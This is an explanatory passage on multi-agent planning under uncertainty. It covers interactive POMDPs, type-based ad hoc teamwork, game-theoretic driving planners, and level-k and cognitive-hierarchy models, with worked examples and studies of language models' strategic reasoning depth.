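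If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the left door has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. With one step left, listening has a payoff of −1 and the agent cannot use what it hears. It should open the left door only if p is below 0.1, meaning it is more than 90 percent sure that the tiger is on the right. One growl makes an undecided agent 85 percent sure of the tiger's location, which is not enough. Two growls from the same side make it 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97 percent, sure. Opening the door on the opposite side then has an expected payoff of about 6.7.

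With three steps left, an undecided agent should listen twice, then open a door if the growls match, or listen again if they don't. This plan has an expected total payoff of about 2.7.

Now suppose a second agent plays in the same room, and whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door before the next step. A POMDP can include the second agent only as noise, for example by assuming that each door has a 10 percent chance of opening at every step. The tiger may now move between growls, so two matching growls make the first agent only 95 percent sure, and the plan's expected payoff falls to about 1.0. The first agent also cannot infer when the second has become confident and is about to open a door, because the noise stays the same however long they play.

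### States that include the other agent

The I-POMDP replaces the state s with an interactive state (s, mⱼ), which combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent, j. Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over these pairs, so it can represent both that the tiger is probably on the left and that j probably knows this. With more agents, the interactive state includes a model of each other agent.

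A model of agent j contains j's past observations, a rule that turns them into probabilities of actions, and a description of how j receives observations. An intentional model treats j as a rational planner. This model is called j's type, and it consists of j's belief, its possible actions and observations, its understanding of how the world works, its payoffs, and how it values payoffs over time. With such a model, agent i predicts j's actions by solving j's planning problem.

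Simpler models, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call subintentional, don't attribute reasoning to j. In one, all of j's actions are equally likely. In another, called fictitious play, j draws its actions from a fixed distribution, which i estimates from experience. A model can also be a small machine with a few internal states, such as a program that copies its partner's last move.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make two assumptions about models. First, agent i cannot change agent j's model directly, so i can influence what j believes only by changing something j can observe. Second, i cannot observe j's model directly and has to infer it. The second assumption fails for programs that can read each other's code.

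### One belief update

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ and receives observation oᵢ. It updates its belief in four steps:

1. It predicts j's action. Each model mⱼ gives a probability P(aⱼ | mⱼ). An intentional model divides the probability equally among j's best actions and gives the others zero.
2. It predicts how the two actions change the world, using T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ).
3. It weighs each possibility by how well it explains i's own observation, using Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ). This is also how i learns what j did, because it may not see j's action.
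4. It works out what j now believes. Agent i does not know what j observed, so it considers every observation oⱼ, each with probability Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ), and updates j's belief for each.

Together, these steps give

bᵢ′(s′, mⱼ′) ∝ Σ bᵢ(s, mⱼ) P(aⱼ | mⱼ) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over every combination of s, mⱼ, aⱼ and oⱼ in which aⱼ and oⱼ turn the model mⱼ into mⱼ′.

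Suppose neither agent has any idea where the tiger is, and i knows this about j. Agent i predicts that j will listen and then be 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the side the growl came from. Agent i also listens and hears a growl from the left. Its belief is now:

| | j thinks the tiger is on the left | j thinks the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
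| **Tiger on the right** | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Agent i is 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, just as it would be if it were alone. It also believes there is a 74.5 percent chance that j thinks the left is more likely, which helps it predict what j will do next.

To choose an action, agent i solves

To plan a best response, agent i keeps a belief bᵢ over the state s and the other agent's model mⱼ. Each model gives a probability P(aⱼ | mⱼ) for each action aⱼ the other agent might take, which lets agent i calculate the expected reward of each of its own actions. Agent i then chooses the action aᵢ that maximizes the sum of its expected immediate reward and its discounted expected future value: U(bᵢ) = max over aᵢ of [ Σ bᵢ(s, mⱼ) P(aⱼ | mⱼ) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + γ Σ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, bᵢ) U(bᵢ′) ]. Here Rᵢ is agent i's reward function, γ is the discount factor, and bᵢ′ is agent i's updated belief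 after it takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ.

The first sum is the expected payoff of the current step, where Rᵢ is i's payoff function. The second is the expected value, discounted by γ, of the beliefs i might hold afterwards. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals or how j will respond to it.

### The tiger game with two agents

In the two-agent version, neither agent's payoff depends directly on what the other finds. But opening a door resets the tiger's location and makes a creak that the other agent may hear. An agent that listens has a 90 percent chance of correctly hearing which door the other opened, or silence if the other also listened.

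Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solve the game for an agent i that knows nothing about j's beliefs and so treats every value of j's probability for the left door as equally likely. With three steps left, j would open a door only if it were more than 95.5 percent sure. Agent i therefore assigns a 9 percent chance to j opening a door, compared with 20 percent in the noise model.

If i then hears a growl from the left and no creak, it expects j to listen with probability 96.6 percent, open the right door with probability 2.5 percent, and open the left door with probability 0.9 percent. j is more likely to open the right door than the left because j has probably also heard a growl from the left.

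Creaks can reverse i's plan. Suppose i starts out 93 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, with three steps remaining. According to the published solution, i should open a door at once only if it is more than 97.1 percent sure, so it should still listen. Now suppose it hears a growl from the right.

If there was no creak, agent i probably misheard the first growl and remains 69 percent sure the tiger is on the left. After a second growl from the right, it is only 71 percent sure the tiger is on the right, so it should not open a door. If there was a creak with the first growl, agent j has probably opened a door and reset the tiger. Agent i is then 69 percent sure the tiger is on the right after the first growl and about 93 percent sure after the second. It should open the left door, even though it was initially almost certain the tiger was there.

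Modelling j makes no difference to i's expected payoff when only one step is left. With two steps left, i gains from knowing that j will behave differently at the last step. With three, it also gains from tracking what j believes. Agent i expects these gains based on its own beliefs, so they are real only if its models of j are accurate.

### Limiting the levels of belief

If j is also a planner, its belief may include models of i, which include i's beliefs about j, and so on. *State Uncertainty*, a chapter in a 2022 textbook, explains that because of this regress, agents in games with hidden states generally cannot update their beliefs as they would in a POMDP. With infinitely many levels of nesting, even an I-POMDP has no computable exact solution in general.

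Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats the others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the others, and each further level adds models from the level below. In the tiger game above, i is at level 1 and j is at level 0. An agent may fail to predict an opponent that reasons at a higher level than the agent's models cover. Adding levels indefinitely would not remove this problem, as a later section explains.

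If an agent considers M models at each level, the number of ordinary POMDPs it must solve grows exponentially with the number of levels l, to about Mˡ. Ten models and three levels require solving about 1,000. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite and undecidable when it is infinite, so no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon case.

Some useful properties of POMDPs carry over to I-POMDPs with finite levels. An agent can solve the value equation by value iteration, which starts from any guess at U and applies the equation repeatedly. This converges to a single solution, and each round multiplies the error by γ or less. If γ is 0.9 and every payoff is between -100 and 100, 66 rounds starting from U = 0 bring the error below 1.

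The value function U is also piecewise linear and convex, because the expected payoff of any fixed plan is linear in the agent's belief and U is the highest of these lines at each belief. In the one-step tiger game, the lines are 10 − 110p for opening the left door, −1 for listening and 110p − 100 for opening the right door. A planner can therefore store a list of plans instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

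### Moving the problem to the prior

An I-POMDP avoids non-uniqueness because each belief has only one value, and if two actions tie, either is optimal. Two such planners may still fail to coordinate. For example, two hunters with different priors can each plan correctly from their own beliefs and choose different actions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open whether and when I-POMDP agents reach an equilibrium.

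The I-POMDP also deals with incompleteness, since an agent can update its belief after a surprise and plan again. But its new forecast may depend almost entirely on models it had thought very unlikely. In the centipede game, suppose Bob is 99 percent sure that Ann reasons by backward induction and will stop at move 1. She continues, so Bayes' rule moves all his belief to whatever model had the remaining 1 percent. If Ann continues half the time at every move in that model, Bob should continue, because he needs only a one-in-three chance that she will continue again. If she instead slips once and then reasons correctly, he should stop.

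If Bob had given no weight to any model in which Ann continues, Bayes' rule would have left him without a forecast after she continued, as it does off the equilibrium path. Adding a model that gives every action some probability prevents this, but the new forecast may still be poor.

An agent using an I-POMDP therefore chooses a prior over models instead of an equilibrium. It can improve the prior with evidence, whereas the payoffs alone may give it no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. When the agent has little evidence, however, choosing a prior may be just as hard as choosing an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi considered giving more weight to models that a shorter program could describe. This is a reasonable default, but a model's simplicity is not evidence that it describes a particular partner.

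### Sampling and search

Most later methods avoid computing the whole belief. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents it with a set of samples called particles, each of which combines a possible state of the world with a possible model of the other agent. After each step, the planner moves every particle forward and weights it by how well it explains the latest observation. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which concentrates computation on the more likely possibilities.

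To move one particle forward, the planner has to predict the other agent's action and update that agent's belief, which is itself a set of particles, so the total still grows exponentially with the number of levels. With 100 particles at each level, two levels need about 10,000 particles and three need about a million. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sample the observations in the planner's lookahead, which reduces the number of possible futures but does not stop it from growing.

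A planner can save more work by planning only from its current belief. In Monte Carlo tree search, it simulates many futures and spends most of its effort on the actions that have done well so far. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) applies this search to I-POMDPs but finds that some explicit reasoning about beliefs is hard to avoid, because the simulated partner must also be able to learn.

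In *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023) represent each type of partner as a fixed policy, without modeling the partner's beliefs. The policy maps the partner's past observations and actions to probabilities for its next action. The planner keeps a belief over the state of the world, the partner's policy and what the partner has seen. It can then predict the partner's next action from a policy without solving the partner's planning problem.

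Before play starts, the planner simulates 1,000 episodes for each combination of policies and records the average payoffs. During the search, it uses the same formula as the logit response to favour policies that did well against the partner's likely policies. Schwartz and colleagues tested the method in games with up to four agents and about 10¹⁴ states, where it found better plans than the previous best method in much less time. They also proved that with enough search the method approaches the best possible plan, if the partner uses one of the listed policies and the prior over them is correct.

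*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) compares 13 planners on maps with up to 50 agents. Each planner controls one agent, which has to reach its goal without hitting the others. The planner does not know the other agents' goals, so it treats every empty cell as a possible goal, or type, for each of them. This gives 818 types per agent on the largest map. The table shows the controlled agent's average route length when the other agents mostly headed for goals of their own. A collision counted as the longest route allowed, 256 steps on the largest map.

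| Planner | 2 agents, 8×8 map | 4 agents, 12×12 map | 50 agents, 32×32 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the others** | 7.3 | 13.4 | 182 |
| **Computes an equilibrium for likely goals and follows it** | 6.1 | 11.5 | 163 |
| **Searches all actions a few steps ahead** | 4.7 | 8.3 | too slow |
| **Searches by sampling** | 5.5 | 11.7 | 119 |
| **Avoids any move that could cause a collision** | 5.0 | 8.4 | 75 |

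Following an equilibrium was never the best method, because the other agents were not following it. An equilibrium was more useful for estimating the value of positions at the end of a search, which is how the planners in the two search rows used it. With 50 agents, sampling could not cover enough possibilities, and a cautious rule did better. A planner using this rule also goes around agents that have stopped moving, which relies on knowing that agents stay at their goals. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences at the top of the first two columns mean little.

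### Working with unfamiliar teammates

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never met. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: the agents have not coordinated in advance, the newcomer does not control the others, and the others behave collaboratively. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to work from 2005 and its formal definition to 2010. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a 1996 study of repeated games with one teammate the pioneering work, and reviews newer models for teams whose members can join or leave.

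In the type-based approach, designers prepare a list of teammate types and train a best response to each one. The agent begins with a prior over the types and updates it as it observes its teammate's actions. Suppose a kitchen robot's prior gives equal probability to its teammate being a cook, who goes to the stove 80 percent of the time, or a courier, who goes there 30 percent of the time. If the teammate goes to the stove three times in a row, the probability that it is a cook rises to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³), or about 95 percent.

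The simplest way to act on this belief is to play the best response to the most likely type. *ReCollab* (2025) describes agents that do this, using a language model to identify the teammate's type from its behaviour. Responding only to the most likely type can fail when a wrong guess leads to a large loss. For example, a hunter that is 80 percent sure its partner always hunts stags would choose Stag by this rule, although Hare is the best response to its full belief.

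An agent may also need to find out what its team is trying to do. *RecBayes* (2025) treats each combination of a team and a task as one possibility, and updates the probability of each from the agent's own partial observations. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a representation of partners' strategies to help it adapt to new people. In a study with 119 participants, it earned higher team scores than both comparison agents. Participants also trusted it more than they trusted a best-response baseline.

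A list of types is useful only if real teammates resemble the types on it. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) show that the choice of training partners strongly affects how robust an agent is. They improve the agent's worst results by training it against an adversarial prior over partners.

### Estimating goals while acting

Robots and vehicles often have to plan around agents whose capabilities are known but whose goals are not. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) maintains probabilities that another driver is yielding, merging aggressively or cruising. It can also choose manoeuvres that help distinguish these intentions.

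*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes two ways to plan such probes. An explicit method adds a bonus for gaining information to the planner's objective. An implicit method instead accounts for how the planner's beliefs will change and what it could then do.

Suppose a self-driving car is planning a merge and estimates that another driver will yield with probability 0.6. Merging has a payoff of 10 if the driver yields and −30 otherwise, and waiting has a payoff of 0. Merging at once has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. If edging towards the lane reduces the payoff by 1 and reveals whether the driver will yield, the car can edge over and merge only if the driver will yield, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. An implicit planner finds this plan without a bonus for gaining information. An explicit planner with too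 large a bonus might edge over even when it had no plan to merge.

The planner also has to decide whether to plan for only the most likely intention of the other agents or for the whole distribution of possible intentions. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) compares the two in 500 simulations of crossing an intersection and 500 of merging. Using the whole distribution kept the vehicles further apart at their closest point. The paper's method still computes an equilibrium, in which each vehicle is uncertain about the others' intentions. *Driving is a Game* (2025) instead combines prediction and planning through repeated best responses.

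In *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise I-POMDPs because they reason only to a finite level and require too much computation as levels are added. Their robots avoid nested beliefs by computing an equilibrium for the next few steps, in which each robot's plan depends on what it may see. In one test, a drone chases another, and each can see clearly only in the direction it is flying. The pursuer is penalised more the farther it is from the evader.

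When neither drone planned for future observations, the pursuer's average cost was 12.6. It fell to 10.0 when only the pursuer planned this way and rose to 14.0 when only the evader did. Each average comes from 20 trials and has a standard error between 1.2 and 1.9, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. In a version with obstacles to hide behind, planning for future observations made the evader easier to catch, perhaps because it remembered only its last six observations.

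Equilibrium selection then becomes a problem again. In one run, the pursuer computed an equilibrium in which the evader would turn right at the boundary, while the evader computed one in which it turned left, so the pursuer chased it in the wrong direction. Krusniak and colleagues reduced such failures by, in effect, treating each equilibrium as a type. Each drone computed several equilibria and divided its particles among them, so that it could use later observations to favour the right one.

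An agent can also misjudge another when both are learning about each other. Suppose a car's speed at an intersection is 10 + 2(its own aggressiveness) − 2(its estimate of the other car's). Car A has an aggressiveness of 1 and car B has 3, but B wrongly thinks that A's is 3, so B drives at 10. If A assumes that B knows A's aggressiveness, A will infer from this speed that B's is 1. A may then pull out in front of a car that is much less willing to give way than A thinks.

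*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) corrects this bias by having each agent also track what the other currently believes about it. In the example, A would know that B's estimate was 3 and would correctly infer that B's own aggressiveness was 3. In the paper's intersection simulation, agents that assume the other is fully informed can collide, while agents using the correction cross safely.

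The method requires each agent to know how the other learns and, ideally, what estimate it started from. Soltanian and Zhang expect errors about the starting estimate to shrink over time, whereas the bias from treating the other agent as fully informed persists. Two cars from the same manufacturer could share this information in advance, but a car that meets a human driver would have to estimate it from data on how people learn.

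## Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

A planner that uses nested models of other agents has to stop the nesting somewhere, and the best place to stop depends on how far the others reason. Economists have studied this question in people since the 1990s, mostly with level-k models. A level-0 agent does not think about the others at all and may simply choose at random. A level-1 agent best-responds to level 0, a level-2 agent best-responds to level 1, and so on. If a(k) is the action of a level-k agent and BR stands for the best response, then

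a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)).

Every agent above level 0 best-responds to its belief about the others, but that belief may be wrong because the agent assumes that the others reason exactly one step less than it does. Apart from ties, the model gives each level a single action, even in a game with several equilibria.

### The guessing game

In the standard example, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player therefore picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player picks about 22, and a level-3 player picks about 15.

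It is odd for a level-3 player to assume that nobody reasons at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that each player instead best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but overlooks everyone at its own level or higher. It therefore believes that the share of players at a lower level h is f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)).

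With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2 and 20 percent at higher levels. A level-2 player believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. It therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, about 27.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the hierarchy with τ = 1.5 |
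|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| **1** | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| **2** | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| **3** | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| **4** | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| **10** | 0.9 | 22.3 |

If people follow this hierarchy, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. Deeper thinkers in the hierarchy guess closer to the winning number because their beliefs cover more of the population, whereas in the level-k model they guess below it and lose.

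The hierarchy still makes some doubtful predictions. In a guessing game with two players, the lower number always wins, so the model predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that people choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but much less often than the model predicts.

### Why level 0 matters so much

In the stag hunt, the assumption about how level-0 players behave determines which equilibrium a level-k model selects. If level-0 players choose at random, Hare is the best response, so players at level 1 and above all choose Hare. If level-0 players always choose Stag, everyone above them chooses Stag too.

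Camerer and colleagues prove that once one level plays its part of a pure-strategy equilibrium, all higher levels do too. The next level up faces the same mixture of lower-level agents as before, plus some who play the equilibrium action. That action is a best response to each group, and therefore to any combination of the two.

If level-0 players choose at random, level-k reasoning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games like this one. Camerer and colleagues call random choice a placeholder that later work could replace. A designer who knows that newcomers to the village usually copy the stag hunters should replace it, but then the designer's knowledge of the village determines which equilibrium is selected.

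Random level-0 play gives every action a positive probability. This rules out empty threats, much as trembling-hand perfection does, and it means players never have to apply Bayes' rule to an event of probability zero.

In other games, the choice never settles as the level rises. Suppose the two drivers meet at a crossing, this time without a traffic light. Each should wait if the chance of the other going is above 1/3. A random level-0 driver goes half the time, so level 1 waits, level 2 goes, level 3 waits, and so on. Two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to wait.

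*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes Nash equilibrium as the result of letting k grow without limit. That is true of level-k reasoning in the guessing game but not at this crossing, where the action keeps alternating from one level to the next.

The cognitive hierarchy model works better here. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 driver thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will go, so it goes. A level-3 driver puts the chance at 45 percent and waits, as does every higher level. Overall, 36 percent of drivers go, close to the 33 percent of the mixed equilibrium, although no driver looks for an equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues use a similar argument to explain experiments in which people choose whether to enter a market. The number who enter is close to the equilibrium number even when people play only once and can't learn from earlier rounds.

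### How far people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds. In the first round, the 67 people who played the two-thirds version guessed 36.7 on average, and none chose 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. The best guess, given everyone else's guesses, was about 25. When the winning number was half the average instead of two-thirds, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, as the model predicts.

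Guesses then fell from round to round, with the average in one group dropping from 37.7 to 3.2. Nagel thinks this was mostly not due to deeper reasoning. If people start from the previous round's average, say 30, a level-2 guess is about 13. By this measure, the most common depth was 2 in every round, so people were reasoning about as far as before from a lower starting point. A simple learning rule explained the changes better than deeper reasoning did. In about 73 percent of cases, people adjusted how far they went below the previous average in the direction that would have worked better in the last round.

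However, the guessing game cannot show that people reason by level-k. Suppose a player notices that two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, rules out higher guesses, and treats the rest as equally likely. That player expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, as a level-2 player does.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games that separate these ways of thinking. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more by guessing closer to the target times the partner's guess. Suppose you can guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and your partner can guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. The rules then give different guesses:

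- At level 1, you expect your partner's guess to average 600, so you guess 420.
- At level 2, you expect a level-1 partner to guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so you guess 273.
- If you instead rule out your partner's guesses above 1.3 × 500 = 650 and treat the rest as equally likely, you guess about 333.
- In equilibrium, you guess 210 and your partner guesses 300.

Eighty-eight people played these 16 games with a new partner each time and no feedback. For each of 43 players, one rule predicted the exact guess in at least 7 games, which is very unlikely by chance because each game allows hundreds of guesses. Of these 43, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 equilibrium.

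In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing experiment, players had to look up the targets and ranges, so the researchers could see what information each player used. From the lookups and guesses together, they reliably classified 55 of the 88 players, 44 of them at levels 1 to 3. The other 33 did not reliably fit any of the rules, even though the experiment was designed to detect those rules.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a simpler test in 2012, the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious choice for someone who ignores the other player (level 0) is 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. About three-quarters of the students in their experiment chose one of these three numbers.

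In equilibrium, each player mixes the numbers from 15 to 20. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so asking for 19 must also pay 20 on average, which requires the other player to choose 20 with a probability of 5 percent. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17, and 25 percent each for 16 and 15. Equilibrium therefore predicts that half the players will choose 15 or 16, but only about 7 percent of the students did.

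### Predicting people in new games

Levels are easy to see in these games, but not in most others. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) combined ten sets of experiments covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested how well it predicted people's choices in the rest.

The best of the existing models combined levels of reasoning with logit responses, which make costlier mistakes rarer. It beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, which lack logit responses, and quantal response equilibrium, which lacks levels. Limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive mistakes therefore seem to be separate features of how people play. A simpler model, a Poisson hierarchy with logit responses, did even better with only two parameters to estimate, the average level and the precision of the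 responses.

Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82 percent of the games, some people chose actions that have zero probability in every equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore let the equilibrium model include some purely random choices, and the version that best fit the data treated well over half of all choices as random.

Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated an average reasoning level between 0.70 and 0.76, lower than the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues had proposed as a reasonable guess for many games. In the best existing model, about 32 percent of people were at level 0, 42 percent at level 1 and 26 percent at level 2, although many studies assume that level 0 exists only in other players' minds.

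A high share of level-0 players could also mean that the model is missing something, since a person with an unusual but sensible strategy may look random. Wright and Leyton-Brown take seriously the possibility that some people really do play non-strategically, because the share stayed high even in models that account for mistakes separately.

The disagreement over the average level does not always matter to a planner. In the guessing game, the winning number is about 22 if the average level is 1.5 and about 27 if it is 0.73. In Nagel's data, the best guess was between these two numbers. A planner that assumed equilibrium and guessed 0 would have done much worse than one using either estimate.

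Estimates also vary widely between games. The average level was 1.43 in one of the ten data sets, while most had averages below 1. In the four games with more than five actions per player, the average was 0.22. A planner could handle this variation if each person had a stable level, or if the people who reasoned furthest in one game also did so in others. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested both ideas in 2015 with two families of games. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families, and a person who ranked above another in one family was no more likely to do so in the other. A level estimated in one game is therefore weak evidence of the same person's level in a different kind of game.

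An action may also fail to reveal a player's level. In the stag hunt with a random level 0, a hunter who chooses Hare could be at any level. At the crossing, levels 1 and 3 both wait. Of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown studied, 108 have just three actions per player, so each of those games can separate only a few levels.

### Language models told or shown an opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed their games to avoid this problem by requiring each level to have its own action, up to the depth they wanted to test. A negotiation game from earlier research doesn't meet this condition. If two agents divide a pile of items and each wants every item, the best response to any claim is to claim whatever is left. Level 1 therefore claims what level 0 leaves, and level 2 claims the same items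 as level 0.

Their tests used four games:

- **Modified 11–20.** Players ask for 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other and 8 for exactly 1 less. Successive levels choose 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- **All-pay auction.** Players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. A tie splits the prize. Level 0 bids nothing and each further level bids 1 more.
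- **Nash demand.** Two players each demand part of 20. If the demands fit, both receive them. Otherwise the lower demand gets 80 percent of what it asked for and the other gets nothing. Successive levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on to 11, and level 10 demands 9.
- **Ring 11–20.** Five players sit in a ring and choose from 1 to 20, with bonuses that depend on their neighbours' numbers. Successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

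In the first three games, a model could find the pattern after one step and extend it without strategic reasoning. This is harder in the ring, because a model that kept subtracting 3 would go from 11 to 8 instead of 18.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second condition, it shows results for the least noisy of three kinds of record.

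| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three | Shown past moves: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modified 11–20** | 49 | 88.5–91 | 80.5–90.5 |
| **All-pay auction** | 54 | 87.5–92.5 | 10–18 |
| **Nash demand** | 49 | 83.5–88 | 0.5–2.5 |
| **Ring 11–20** | 41 | 71–87 | 55–66 |

When told the level, every model was within one level of the correct one in more than 80 percent of its answers in each game. The models reasoned much more deeply than people usually do, but their instructions set the depth. Sonnet's errors came mostly from stopping one step too early, and the individual best responses it calculated were usually correct. It began stopping short at about the point where the prompts switched from phrases such as "deeply strategic thinker" to numbered levels. Zhang and Sarkar note that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the greater depth.

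The low scores for inferring a level from past moves are harder to interpret. An answer counts as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely action. But the opponents' moves vary because they come from a logit response, so the best response to the whole record can differ from the answer counted as correct.

In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent whose moves come from the formula, at the precision used for the table, demands 19 about 41 percent of the time and less than 19 nearly all the rest of the time. The answer scored as correct is 18, which earns only about 5.9 on average against this opponent. A demand of 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that planned well from the record would be marked wrong.

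The same problem affects the auction. A level-1 opponent bids 1 about two-thirds of the time and usually bids more otherwise. The answer scored as correct, 2, earns about 7.4 on average, but 3 earns about 8.1. In this game, the models were within one level of the scored answer 77.5 to 89.5 percent of the time, as we would expect if they were responding to the whole record. The accuracy figures do not show whether their misses were toward 3.

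In the modified 11–20 game, the opponent's moves vary much less, so the scored answer is usually also the best response to the record, and accuracy was high. The main exception is the deepest level, where the scored answer is 50 but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to level 0. However, the opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70.

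These results therefore do not show that the models were bad at planning from past play. A fairer test would score each answer by its payoff against the opponent whose play was recorded.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for written reasoning in which the model considered what the opponent expected it to do. Each model was more accurate when it reasoned this way. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 percent with such reasoning and 19 percent without it. However, Sonnet reasoned this way in only 6 percent of trials, and the difference in accuracy may partly reflect which games prompted the reasoning.

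### Levels estimated from language models' choices

Other researchers let language models choose freely and estimate their levels from those choices. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 15 small games played for 30 rounds each. With no extra help, their estimated average levels in a level-k model ranged from 0.66 to 1.13, similar to estimates for people.

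Showing the models every earlier round raised the estimates for all six, to between 1.03 and 1.54. Letting each model discuss the game with a copy of itself acting as an adviser lowered five of the estimates, including GPT-4o's, which fell from 1.10 to 0.60. Only DeepSeek's rose, from 0.66 to 0.95.

Liu and colleagues interpret these changes as better and worse strategic reasoning, but they could have other explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at every level above 0 defect, so a model that decides to cooperate will look like a level-0 player or one who makes mistakes, however carefully it has reasoned. Talking to an adviser may have made some models more cooperative. Seeing past rounds could also have raised the estimates by helping the models predict other players' choices, even if they reasoned no further than before, as in the later rounds of Nagel's experiment.

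Teo argues that language models retrieve a level of reasoning they associate with a kind of game and then keep it. The evidence comes from 360 combinations of settings for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model's answers concentrated on one or two numbers, while people's answers were spread across several levels. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, widened the spread around its usual answer but did not produce a mixture of levels. Combining different models and settings came closer to the human spread. A designer who wants to simulate people should therefore use a varied population rather than many copies of one model.

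The largest model answered 44.4 at every temperature. This is two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50, so the level we assign it depends on which starting point we assume. Nagel found that a starting point of 100 did not fit most people's answers, but it may fit this model's.

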